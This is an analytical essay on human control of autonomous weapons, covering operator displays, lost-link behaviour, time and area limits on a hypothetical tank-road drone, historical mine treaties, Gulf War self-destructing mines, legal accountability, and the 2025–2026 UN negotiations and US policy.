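| Part of the display | What it shows at 9:00 a.m. |
|---|---|
| Mode | Will attack unless stopped |
| First strike | 90% range: 9:07 a.m. to 4:08 p.m. Even odds by 10:39 a.m. |
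| Last observation | Video: 2 seconds old. Scout's traffic count: 3 hours 30 minutes old |
| Assumptions that void the authorisation if they fail | Daylight: holds. Dry road: holds. Fewer than eight heavy vehicles an hour: holds. Enemy still using the road: unknown |
| Time left to stop an attack | No target. After an alert: 15 seconds, counting down |

The forecast updates as time passes. If nothing has happened by 10:00 a.m., the time by which the odds are even moves from 10:39 a.m. to 11:39 a.m. Without this update, an operator might expect the event at 10:39 a.m. and relax until then.

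The third line gives two ages so that a live picture doesn't make old intelligence look current. The "unknown" on the fourth line is equally important, because designers would have to guess if the display could show only "holds" or "failed".

The last line shows 15 seconds, although the drone gives 20 seconds' notice, because transmission and turning away take five. The operator in the earlier example needed 10 seconds to notice an alert and 15 to decide. Even if an alarm made the operator notice instantly, deciding would take all 15 seconds, so this drone still needs to give earlier warning.

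One person can probably keep track of these five lines during a quiet hour, but nobody should have to read them during a 15-second countdown. An alert should replace them with the live picture, a marker on the target and a stop button. An operator with four drones would have 20 lines to follow, and two alerts could still arrive at the same time. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* considers letting people choose how much explanation they see. That might reduce clutter, but an operator who trusts the weapon could hide information that would make them doubt it.

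The times on the second line look more precise than they are, because they depend on a scout's count of five tanks in ten hours. Including the uncertainty in that count widens the range from 7 minutes to 7 hours to about 3 minutes to 20 hours. "Possible now, and quite likely today" would be more accurate than "10:39 a.m.", though less useful for planning. The display could show the rough message first and give the figures on request.

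A percentage for each target would raise similar problems. Puscas asks what an operator should do with an 87% probability that a target is legitimate, whether that is enough to attack, and what the other 13% means. It might be better to show the live image beside pictures of a tank and a bulldozer, so the operator can compare them. The research discussed here includes no test of such a display on real weapons similar to the invented one.

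**Loss of the link.** If the link fails at 9:00 a.m. and the weapon is set to continue, the worst display would freeze with its reassuring "holds" labels still on screen. A better one would immediately mark the video "lost" and the assumptions "unknown", and change the last line to "cannot stop".

The interface could also replace the forecast with the chance that the weapon has already struck. If the original traffic estimate still holds, that chance is 34% after one hour, 72% after three and 95% after seven. These figures can help a commander decide whether to keep an ambulance off the road, but they do not show what the weapon hit.

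A predictable lost-link routine would make the display more useful. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe a military drone that starts a countdown when it loses contact, then flies to a set area, waits there, and returns or lands. An operator who knew the timings could use a clock to work out which stage the drone should have reached, without receiving any signal, though a damaged drone might not follow the routine. The operator could no longer track the routine this way if the drone chose its own landing site from what it sensed.

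### What neither the weapon nor the operator knows

An interface can show the operator information from the weapon, such as its mode or next target. It can also send the weapon a command based on something only the operator knows, such as a report that refugees are approaching. The experiments mostly test these exchanges. In the 2016 study, outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent, made the software's recommendations wrong. In the 2024 study, the participants' map showed the conditions that the software had missed.

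A supervisor on the tank road may have no such map. If a family is sheltering behind a wall, out of the camera's view, neither the drone nor the operator can see them. A transparent display would accurately show that the software had found no people, and a careful operator might approve the strike after a full minute of thought. A second drone, a scout or a telephone call from the village could reveal the family, but somebody has to arrange these additional sources before the alert.

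## Limits set before activation

Limits that a commander sets before activation keep working even when nobody can reach the weapon and extra reports no longer help. They can restrict how long the weapon may attack, in what area, against which types of target and how many times. A UN expert group's draft rules, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), list all four limits. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a further text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

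### Half an hour on the tank road

The invented weapon beside the tank road attacks 0.40 tanks an hour and, by mistake, 0.02 construction vehicles. The earlier model gives the chance that its first strike comes within T hours and is a mistake:

(1 − exp(−0.42 × T)) × 0.02/0.42

If the commander leaves the weapon active for six hours, this chance is about 4.4%, and the chance of a correct first strike is about 88%. With a 30-minute limit, the chances are 0.9% and 18%.

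Both chances fall by the same factor, so a tank is still 20 times as likely as a construction vehicle to be the first thing the weapon hits. The time limit doesn't make the weapon any better at distinguishing the two. An army that wanted to destroy as many tanks as before would have to activate the weapon about five times as often, and would expect to hit just as many construction vehicles.

A time limit shortens the period in which the weapon can strike, so the commander's assessment has less time to go out of date. Suppose tank traffic falls tenfold an hour after activation and the commander doesn't find out. A weapon with a 30-minute limit has already switched off. With a six-hour limit, the chance of a mistaken strike rises to 7.3% and the chance of a correct one falls to 44%, so a correct strike is now only about six times as likely as a mistaken one.

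If a weapon is limited to half an hour of operation, the commander knows when the danger from it should end. The commander still doesn't know whether or when the weapon will attack in that time, or which vehicle it will strike, and a bus can arrive three minutes after activation.

### How long is short enough

The right time limit depends on how quickly the scene changes. In an earlier example, the weapon couldn't detect some changes that would make its commander call off the attack, and these occurred on average once every 20 hours. The chance that at least one such change has occurred after T hours is 1 − exp(−T/20). To keep this chance below 5%, a commander needs a limit of about one hour.

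For small risks, there is a simple approximation:

time limit = accepted risk × average time between changes

At the same 5% risk, the limit would be about six minutes on a village street where such a change happens every two hours, and about two days in deep water where it happens every 1,000 hours. A single maximum for all weapons would be too loose in the village or needlessly strict at sea. But commanders can rarely measure how often the relevant facts change, and a commander who wants a long mission has a motive to assume that they change slowly.

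The time limit should run from when someone last checked the scene, which may be well before activation. If a scout left the road 30 minutes before launch and the drone takes 20 minutes to get there, a one-hour limit leaves 10 minutes for the search.

Engineers can build a maximum duration into the weapon, but they don't know where or when people will use it. *Operationalising human control*, a Grounded Curiosity article by a Red Cross legal adviser, argues that human input in earlier phases can't substitute for control at the point of use. A two-hour limit set at the factory is a useful backstop, but somebody still has to decide whether two hours is acceptable at the particular place and time of use.

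### Area, target type and number of strikes

A limit on area reduces uncertainty about where the weapon will strike. It also limits how many objects a searching drone will encounter that resemble its targets. If tanks and the construction vehicles that could be mistaken for them are spread evenly, a smaller area reduces the chances of both correct and mistaken strikes, as a shorter time does.

Traffic is rarely even, though, and a commander who knows the area can use this. If half the construction vehicles turn off at a quarry while the tanks drive on, placing the weapon beyond the quarry halves the rate of mistaken attacks to 0.01 an hour. The chance that the first engagement is wrong then falls from about 5% to 2.4%. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that users could also program a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and areas where civilians are likely to be.

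A commander cannot tell from a boundary who will be inside it at the time of the strike. The warhead's effects may also reach beyond the boundary, and a drone that miscalculates its position may cross it.

A limit on target type reduces uncertainty about what kind of object the weapon will attack and can make the weapon more discriminating. Suppose engineers tighten the tank profile so that the weapon attacks 60% of passing tanks instead of 80%, and 0.2% of construction vehicles instead of 1%. Over six hours, the chance of a mistaken first strike falls from 4.4% to 1.1%, while the chance of a correct one falls only from 88% to 83%. Whether engineers can achieve this depends on the sensors and on how similar the vehicles look.

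Boulanin and colleagues consider weapons that attack only typical military objects, such as tanks, less worrying than weapons that attack vehicles civilians also use. They find weapons that target people particularly problematic, because a person can surrender or be wounded at any moment. Even a weapon with a perfect target profile for tanks has this problem, because a tank's crew can also surrender or be wounded.

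A limit on the number of engagements caps the harm from a repeated error. The weapon on the tank road has only one warhead, but suppose another weapon could fire many times and fog made its software treat every construction vehicle as a tank. Two pass every hour, so it would attack about 12 in six hours. With a limit of two engagements, it would stop after the second, but the limit would not prevent the first mistake.

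A cap on each weapon also does not cap the whole operation, because an army can deploy many weapons. If it places 20 single-warhead weapons beside 20 similar roads for six hours, the chance of at least one mistaken strike is about 59%, assuming mistakes on different roads are independent. A half-hour limit would reduce this to about 17%.

### The one-hour rule of 1907

In 1907, states agreed on a time limit for a weapon that attacks without a person choosing the moment. The Hague convention on submarine mines, in the text published by the US State Department, forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed their target.

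These rules set a strict time limit because nothing limits where a drifting mine can go. In a current of two knots, it moves two nautical miles in an hour and more than 300 in a week. The convention is more lenient with anchored mines because they stay where the crew put them. Warring states must do their utmost to make these mines harmless "within a limited time". If nobody is watching the mines any longer, states must also announce the danger zone to shipping as soon as military needs permit.

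The one-hour limit for a drifting mine to become harmless starts when the crew stops controlling it, even if they laid it much earlier. A similar rule for drones would start the time limit when the link to the operator fails.

The convention applies only if all the states fighting are parties to it, and states without suitable mines promised only to convert theirs as soon as possible. A legal study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war. The convention also effectively leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a ship without touching it. Even so, the study finds that it influenced customary law (binding rules that develop from what states do) on sea mines.

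### Expiry in the 1996 mine protocol

Expiry is a built-in end to a weapon's ability to attack. Many searching drones expire when their fuel runs out, which takes 2.5 hours for the Harpy. A mine or a solar-powered drone can wait much longer, so its designers have to add an expiry.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) limits how long anti-personnel mines can stay active if armed forces drop them from aircraft or deliver them by artillery, rocket or mortar. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that disables it when an essential component, such as the battery, runs out. Together, the two mechanisms must leave no more than one activated mine in 1,000 working after 120 days.

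Out of 10,000 activated mines, up to 1,000 could therefore fail to self-destruct in the first month, and up to ten could still work as mines after four months. If self-destruction only just meets the standard, the back-up has to disable 99 of every 100 remaining mines.

Under the protocol, anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must either meet the same figures, which limit how long they stay active, or lie in a marked area that soldiers monitor and protect, with a fence or by other means, to keep civilians out. The soldiers must also clear the mines before they abandon the area, unless another state's forces take over responsibility. Mines that spray fragments in one direction need no marking or fence for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays close by and soldiers keep civilians away.

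The rule for remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines is much weaker. These mines need both a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up, but only "to the extent feasible". The protocol gives no number of days and says only that the mine should stop working when it no longer serves its military purpose. This rule would apply to the camera-equipped anti-tank mine imagined earlier if an aircraft dropped it. States could also postpone complying with the figures for older anti-personnel mines for up to nine years after the protocol entered into force.

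### Self-destructing mines in Kuwait

The best-documented field evidence comes from the 1991 Gulf War, before the protocol existed. American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines, with timers set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, according to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002). The Pentagon said the self-destruct mechanism was 99.99% reliable, which implies about 12 failures. A contractor that later cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported finding 1,977 American mines that had failed.

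This count is questionable. It includes 746 mines of one anti-tank type, although the Department of Defense had reported firing only 432 of that type, and GAO could not resolve the difference. The Department of Defense (2004) also objected that GAO had confused unexploded ordnance with landmines and so implied too high a failure rate.

That objection is partly valid for GAO's wider discussion of unexploded munitions, but the figure of 1,977 covers only mines. Without the disputed type, the count is still 1,231, about a hundred times as many as the Pentagon's reliability figure implies for the whole war. A Pentagon programme manager who visited the clearance operation also considered the contractor's methods thorough and accurate.

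If both totals are right, at least 1.7% of the mines failed, and the true rate could be higher because other contractors cleared the rest of Kuwait. The Army's own figures also exceed 0.01%. According to its 1998 field manual, 2% to 5% of such mines fail to self-destruct as intended. In a 2000 Army study, the disputed anti-tank type had a dud rate of over 7% with a short timer and over 10% with a long one. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against landmines, cites trade press reports of court documents that described 40% of another type as hazardous duds.

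Several of these rates would meet the protocol's 10% limit. The comparison is rough, however, because the limit covers only activated mines, and some duds never armed. In one test, 66 of 564 mines failed, but only one was identified as a dud that could still explode.

In almost 67,000 Pentagon proving-ground trials over 14 years, no mine remained live past its expiry time. By the 3/n rule, this would support a failure rate below about one in 22,000 on similar ground, but according to military manuals, these mines are less reliable on sand, snow, hillsides and hard surfaces. Testers therefore have to measure an expiry mechanism's error rate on the ground where soldiers will use the weapon.

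Bomb-disposal teams allow for late explosions. The longest timer runs for 15 days, but the procedure for one type of mine is to wait 22 days and then normally destroy any duds from a distance. Even a dead battery may not make a mine safe. Former employees of the contractor said they had experienced what they thought were American mines exploding without any apparent trigger more than a year after the war.

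### Authorisation that lapses unless renewed

A commander can combine a short limit with a long mission by making the authorisation lapse unless someone renews it. For example, the weapon may be allowed to attack for half an hour, after which it must hold its fire until it receives new permission. If the communications link breaks, the authorisation expires at the end of the current period.

Renewal confirms that the commander still wants the weapon active, but its value in preventing mistaken strikes depends on how well the commander checks the situation first. If the commander renews every half-hour without checking new information, the chances over six hours are the same as with a single six-hour authorisation, 88% for a correct first strike and 4.4% for a mistaken one.

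Suppose again that most of the tanks leave the road after an hour. This time a scout reports it within half an hour, and the commander lets the authorisation lapse. The chance of a mistaken strike over the whole mission is then at most 2.3%, compared with 7.3% if the weapon had stayed active for six hours. The chance of a correct strike falls from 44% to about 34%, because the weapon can no longer hit the few tanks still using the road.

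Operators may start renewing authorisations out of habit, just as they may approve targets out of habit. This would be harder to do if renewal required a fresh traffic count instead of a click. An authorisation could also lapse at every change of shift. In the earlier example, the colleague who took over at noon would then have had to renew it personally, and could have learned at that point that the drone was unreliable in rain.

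Lapsing authorisation has a military disadvantage, because an enemy can keep the weapon from firing by jamming the link for long enough. The commander must also decide what a drone should do after its authorisation lapses, and the options are the same as when it loses its link.

### The American time-and-area clause

American policy includes limits on time and area but sets no figures. The Department of Defense wants testing, training and doctrine to provide sufficient confidence that weapons will "complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with commanders' and operators' intentions. If a weapon can't do so, it must terminate the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

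A weapon without a link can't obtain further input, so the clause requires it to stop when its time frame ends, provided that someone has set one. However, a commander who intends a nine-hour search can satisfy the clause by setting a nine-hour limit. It is also unclear whether "engagements" covers the search or only the attack on a target that the weapon has found. The clause would limit deferred engagements much more if it covered the search.

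The directive excludes mines, so American policy on autonomy does not cover the type of weapon for which international law has the most exact expiry rules.

The June 2026 memorandum that ordered an update of the directive also requires a yearly review, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid revision and asked how the department would mitigate them if it shortened testing. Less testing would weaken this clause in particular, because the Gulf War mines suggest that a weapon may fail to stop on time even when its designers expect it to.

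### Is a short limit worth the cost?

Short limits can make a persistent weapon much less useful. On the tank road, the half-hour limit prevents about four-fifths of the correct strikes. The loss may be greater against an enemy who adapts. A Harpy overhead may be useful without attacking, because radar crews have a reason to keep their radars off while it is there. If they learn that it always leaves after half an hour, they can wait until then to turn them back on.

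Renewal resolves this objection if the commander has at least an occasional link to the weapon. Without a link, the commander can let the weapon operate for longer by tightening other limits. Boulanin and colleagues write that systems operating for long periods need narrow target profiles, limits on area, fail-safe mechanisms and controls over the environment. They accept that some weapons used against objects might not need human supervision in narrow circumstances where the other controls give the user enough certainty.

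The table compares these options for the invented weapon. The stricter profile is the one described above, and the last row assumes a road with the same tank traffic but a tenth of the construction traffic.

| Limits on the weapon | Correct first strike | Mistaken first strike | Correct strikes per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours | 88% | 4.4% | 20 |
| 30 minutes | 18% | 0.9% | 20 |
| Six hours, stricter tank profile | 83% | 1.1% | 75 |
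| Six hours, emptier road | 91% | 0.45% | 200 |

On these figures, choosing the emptier road is better in every respect than setting the half-hour limit. A long wait was acceptable for the CAPTOR mine in deep water for the same reason.

But the table is valid only if traffic stays as the commander estimated. If refugees are diverted onto the emptier road in the fourth hour, a weapon with a six-hour limit will still be active when they arrive. The enemy would also have a reason to send the tanks through villages if it learned that these weapons operate only on empty roads.

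The objection is therefore strong against a single short limit for every weapon, but weak where the sea or desert is empty and the target is distinctive. If a weapon without a communications link is used on a road through villages, a long limit would let the commander's assessment go out of date, and a target profile restricted to tanks would not protect a bus beside a tank. A short limit there removes most of the weapon's value, but the civilian traffic that makes the limit necessary is also a good reason to use a weapon that someone can supervise.

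## What law and policy require

A commander who activates a weapon on a village road at six in the morning judges the scene as it is then, but the weapon may not strike until eleven. Most duties in the law of war apply to an "attack", so it matters whether the activation or the strike counts as the attack. The main treaty on the subject, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". This definition does not settle the question when a person acts hours before the violence.

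Article 57 of the protocol sets out the duties of precaution, which apply to the choice of weapons and methods as well as targets. It requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target or the expected harm makes it unlawful, but does not specify who must do this. The United States and Turkey are not parties to the protocol, though the Red Cross considers these core duties binding on every state as customary law.

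### One long attack or several short ones

On one reading of the law, the attack begins when the operator activates the weapon and lasts until the weapon strikes or expires, because the law binds people and activation is the last step a person is sure to take. On the other reading, each engagement is a separate attack, because a drone circling over a road has not yet done violence to anyone. Activating the drone is then a decision to launch attacks later, against targets that nobody has identified.

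States discussed a similar question about mines when they negotiated the protocol. According to the Red Cross's commentary on the treaty, the general feeling was that there is an attack whenever a mine directly endangers a person. On this view, which falls between the two readings, laying a mine in an empty field is not yet an attack. The attack begins when somebody comes close, before the mine explodes.

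Whether a strike is proportionate can depend on whether the attack is the weapon's activation or each engagement. Suppose that for two minutes in every hour, a bus with 20 people on board is so close to the weapon's line of fire that a strike on a tank would kill them all. If tanks arrive at random times, one strike in 30 would kill 20 people, an average of two-thirds of a person per strike. A commander who treats activation as the attack might compare this average with the value of destroying a tank and find it acceptable. If each engagement is an attack, the strike that would kill 20 people has to be judged on its own, and a commander who could see the bus would probably have to call it off.

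The law does not specify how many civilian deaths the destruction of a tank can justify, and "expected" harm does not mean a statistical average. A commander who knows when buses pass a target can foresee the worst case as well as the average. State practice nevertheless gives some support to assessing an attack as a whole. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, it declared that it would judge military advantage from the whole attack, not from isolated parts of it. That makes sense for an air raid in which many aircraft serve one plan. But if a weapon stays active for a week, the same approach could let a commander use military gains on Monday to justify civilian deaths on Thursday.

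Verification is harder to reconcile with the second reading. If a person has to check each target just before each strike, nobody can lawfully use a Harpy without supervision. Defenders of such weapons can argue that the duty covers only what is feasible, and that checking a particular radar isn't feasible without a link. That argument is weak if a supervised drone could have done the same job, because Article 57 also covers the commander's choice of weapon.

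On both readings, the duty to cancel an attack applies before the weapon engages a target. If the attack lasts from activation to strike, the duty plainly applies throughout. If each engagement is a separate attack that begins only in the last 20 seconds, the duty still applies earlier, because people can cancel an attack that has not started yet. A commander who hears at eight o'clock that refugees are heading for the road therefore has to withdraw the weapon, provided there is a way to reach it.

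It is less clear whether the commander must keep a way to hear such news and act on it. If a headquarters has stopped watching, nothing can "become apparent" to it. In *Targeting people*, a paper for the British organisation Article 36, Brehm (2019) writes that an attacker must be in a position to assess the expected civilian harm and to suspend or cancel the attack. Taken literally, this would forbid artillery, because a shell cannot be recalled once fired. The requirement is more convincing if it becomes stricter as the delay before the strike grows. It would then excuse a gunner but not a commander who gives up the ability to recall a weapon for nine hours.

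ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) offers an approach that works on both readings. Users must assess in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it, throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active. They must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. On the tank road, they would have to account for the bus timetable, the building site's working hours and the weekly market. An average of two-thirds of a death per strike would not be enough to establish that every possible strike was lawful. The commander would have to keep the weapon from firing while the bus was near, or not use it.

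The ICRC thinks such an assessment is possible only under strict limits, which keep the number of possible outcomes small. This is a higher standard than armies apply to a patrol, where no officer lists every shot that soldiers might fire. The difference is reasonable, since soldiers can apply the law themselves when they decide whether to fire.

### Who answers for the wrong vehicle

Suppose the weapon destroys a construction vehicle and kills the driver. Nobody chose that vehicle as a target, and the commander did not know it existed.

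The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and it can't avoid that responsibility by blaming software. But it owes compensation under the protocol only if its forces broke a rule. Killing a civilian by mistake is not in itself a breach if the attackers took all feasible precautions. The driver's family may therefore have no one to hold legally liable, even though the strike hit the wrong target.

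Convicting an individual is even harder, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, launching a disproportionate attack is a crime only if the attacker knows that it will cause clearly excessive harm. A commander who knew that the weapon had a 5% chance of hitting a construction vehicle did not know that it would hit one.

If a general orders 1,000 such activations, and each weapon waits until it strikes something, about 48 will hit construction vehicles. The general can predict the number of mistakes fairly well, but not who the victims will be. Artillery has a similar problem, because an army that fires enough shells knows that some will go astray. But the rules on proportionality apply to attacks rather than whole campaigns, so every commander could act lawfully without anyone having to justify the total number of mistakes.

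The doctrine of command responsibility does not fill this gap. It holds superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes if the superiors knew or should have known about them and did nothing. A weapon cannot commit a crime, so the superior has no crime to answer for when software selects the wrong vehicle. The doctrine could still apply to a colonel who ignores officers' criminal use of such weapons.

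Blame therefore depends largely on whether somebody should have foreseen the strike. If engineers knew that the software failed in rain and left this out of the manual, they may be to blame. If the manual mentioned rain and the commander did not read it, the fault shifts to the commander. In the earlier example, the handover at noon passed the power to withdraw the drone from a commander who knew about the rain to one who did not. Because the failure was in the handover, a court or an inquiry would have to find out who was responsible for briefing whom.

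In a transcript of the UN talks, a delegate argued that states must keep the concept of human control to determine who is legally responsible for a violation. A named person with a working stop button is easier to hold to account, but that person can also become a scapegoat. An operator who had 15 seconds to overrule a system that was nearly always right was formally in control, but the people who set the deadline may deserve more of the blame.

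### From the December draft to the September report

Since 2024, a group of government experts has been working on rules that would answer some of these questions. It meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also contains the mine protocol. Its mandate was to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

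The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) would prohibit using lethal autonomous weapons if their effects in an attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances of their use. The draft does not specify whether this means the circumstances at activation or at the strike. For permitted weapons, it says that states *should* ensure human judgement and control through several measures, including the four limits discussed in the previous section and a bar on systems significantly changing their own mission, for example by learning while in use.

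The draft also calls for weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" that destroy or disable themselves. Because of the "and/or", a drone without a communications link could satisfy this clause with a self-destruct timer alone, although nobody could stop it before the timer ran out. The chapter on accountability lists understandable interfaces as a way to promote human responsibility and reduce unintended engagements. A separate clause asks states to counter automation bias "as much as possible".

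UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a further draft in June 2026, a draft report on 7 July, a revision on 3 September and the final report, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September.

The texts became weaker in some places. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft dropped a clause restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 3 September meeting, records further changes. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" would dilute obligations states already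 have.

He also replaced a requirement that people understand the weapon with one that it *can* be understood, because understanding is hard to guarantee. This small change matters when a commander activates the weapon, because a weapon with a clear manual would meet the new wording even if nobody had read the manual.

The following week, In den Bosch summarised the adopted report at a preparatory meeting, which is transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The table combines his summary with the earlier evidence.

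| December 2025 draft | What is known about it by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Kept in July. The chair's summary mentions prohibitions without listing them |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Kept in July. The summary mentions measures for exercising control without listing them |
| No significant change to the mission without a person | Kept in July. Turkey referred to a paragraph on mission parameters hours before adoption |
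| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | Deactivation kept in July. The summary does not name it |
| Use restricted to military objects | The restriction to military objectives by nature was gone by July |
| No manufacture or transfer of weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Paragraph on manufacturing removed on 3 September |
| People understand the weapon's capabilities and effects | Softened. The summary says that its use and effects "can be understood" |
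| Understandable interfaces | The summary mentions measures on accountability without listing them |

The draft's structure therefore survived, but the summary does not show that every limit did. Some may have been lost, because Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs were gone.

The wording on human control also seems to have changed. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), a statement of 1 September, urged states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Turkey, describing the nearly final text three days later, spoke of "control and human judgment". If that wording was adopted, the report is less clear than the draft that a person has to exercise the control.

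States adopted these provisions as elements for a possible instrument, so they are not yet binding. The group recommended that the Review Conference in November endorse them.

### A "specific group of targets"

The limits would apply only to weapons that fit the report's description of lethal autonomous weapon systems in paragraph 25, so delegations argued at length over that paragraph. The description excludes weapons, such as fire-and-forget missiles, that engage only a specific target or "specific group of targets" that people have determined. Setting the characteristics of a weapon's targets is not enough to exclude it.

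Ireland called the exception a loophole. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of an earlier debate in the same session, Ireland's delegate argued that the operator's assessment of a target or group degrades the longer and farther the system operates. Brazil had proposed adding a reference to the moment and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh and others preferred "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine each member of the group. Spain and South Korea considered a second "specific" unnecessary.

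Hours before adoption, the chair recorded how the group understood the phrase, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A specific group is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they name only a class of targets and the weapon selects which objects in that class to attack, the exception does not apply.

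This puts the Harpy clearly among the autonomous weapons, because its crew specifies a type of radar. The drone swarm launched against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier is still hard to classify. Suppose the scouts counted 12 tanks, but by the time the drones arrive, four have driven away and two from another unit have joined the rest. The crew identified a particular formation but never saw the two new tanks. Under Bangladesh's wording, the drones would fall outside the exception if they attacked those two. Under the chair's, whether the exception applies depends on whether this is still the formation the crew identified, and his statement sets no time limit on the identification. Brazil's proposal was meant to address this problem.

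The chair also stressed that the description is based on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected proposals to base it on purpose or primary function. The American categories do take intended use into account. A drone that could operate without its crew, but whose crew always makes the final decision, could therefore be semi-autonomous under the American categories and a lethal autonomous weapon system under the Geneva description.

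### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It said that international humanitarian law already applies fully and that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm in war. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. The United States also opposes new binding rules because it considers existing law sufficient.

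Turkey joined the consensus in September but attached conditions. It said the report creates no new obligations and does not establish human control as a legal standard beyond existing law. It also rejected any reading that would require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. In its view, a weapon may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person authorised beforehand. This view fits the first reading of "attack", in which the main human judgement comes at activation. Turkey does not want the group's work to become the basis for a treaty. It also asked for assurances that states could continue research and industrial activities and would not have to share source code or training data.

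Austria wants a binding protocol because it fears that states will otherwise develop many interpretations, which would undermine the law. It warned that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the remaining disagreements.

The Red Cross wants a treaty that goes beyond the September elements. It would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. In its working paper, the Red Cross argues that it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a weapon that targets people would not pose a serious risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. Police forces or armed groups could also acquire such weapons. For weapons that attack objects, the Red Cross wants to restore the rule limiting them to military objectives by nature. It gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers but is back in civilian service before the weapon strikes.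 A tank is much less likely to change its status in that time.

Russia and the United States are right that existing law already forbids weapons whose effects nobody can limit, and the Red Cross derives much of its position from that law. But the law does not settle whether a nine-hour search is one attack or several, and states that disagree about this can each claim to be complying, which supports Austria's concern about diverging interpretations. If Russia's point about reducing harm is correct, it is a good reason not to ban every autonomous weapon, but a weak reason to oppose a time limit or a stop button, since an accurate weapon can have both.

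A treaty based on the December draft would still leave commanders unsure how long a drone may search. The draft uses words such as "context-appropriate", "adequately" and "timely" and sets no limits in hours or square kilometres. To give commanders a clear limit, negotiators would have to write rules as exact as the mine protocol's rules for some mines, at least for some types of weapon and terrain.

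### Two more years

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, had called for a one-year mandate to write a new protocol.

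Governments agreed that the expert group would spend two years developing an instrument and could recommend its legal form, including a binding protocol. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". According to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in the same article, most countries supported a binding agreement, and the United States and Russia opposed one.

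Because of the change of verb, governments can spend the two years on a text and then decide to make it a political declaration. A mandate to negotiate a protocol would have committed them to aim for binding rules, although each could still have refused to join. A News reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly the month before.

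That majority cannot outvote the others in Geneva, because the convention works by consensus. It could negotiate elsewhere, as states did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel mines outside the convention. Russia says moving the discussion to another forum would be counterproductive. A treaty without Russia or the United States would not bind some of the most important users of these weapons, though it might still influence what other countries buy and build.

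### The American directive

For now, national policy determines most of what a commander may do with such a weapon. The 2023 US directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how much judgment is appropriate or when a person must exercise it, so a decision at activation can be enough. The directive also gives no figures in its clause on time and area, and it requires understandable interfaces without setting a minimum time for an operator to respond.

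President Trump's June 2026 memorandum allowed 90 days for an update. That period ended on 3 September, the day before the UN expert group adopted its report. None of the accounts cited here mentions a published revision, so it is unclear whether the department has changed what it says about human judgment, time limits or interfaces.

A revision could greatly change the policy without changing its best-known phrase. Sari (2026), who compares the US definition with the UN chair's, notes that the US directive defines an operator as a person. The decisions it reserves for operators are therefore human decisions. If a new glossary allowed software to act as an operator, a weapon could count as semi-autonomous even though no person had selected its target.

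The memorandum also shows that national rules can change faster than a treaty. The Pentagon could introduce a maximum search time, or a rule that authorisation lapses when the link fails, long before the talks in Geneva end in 2028. It could remove such a rule just as quickly, and the yearly reviews that the memorandum requires will be opportunities to do either.
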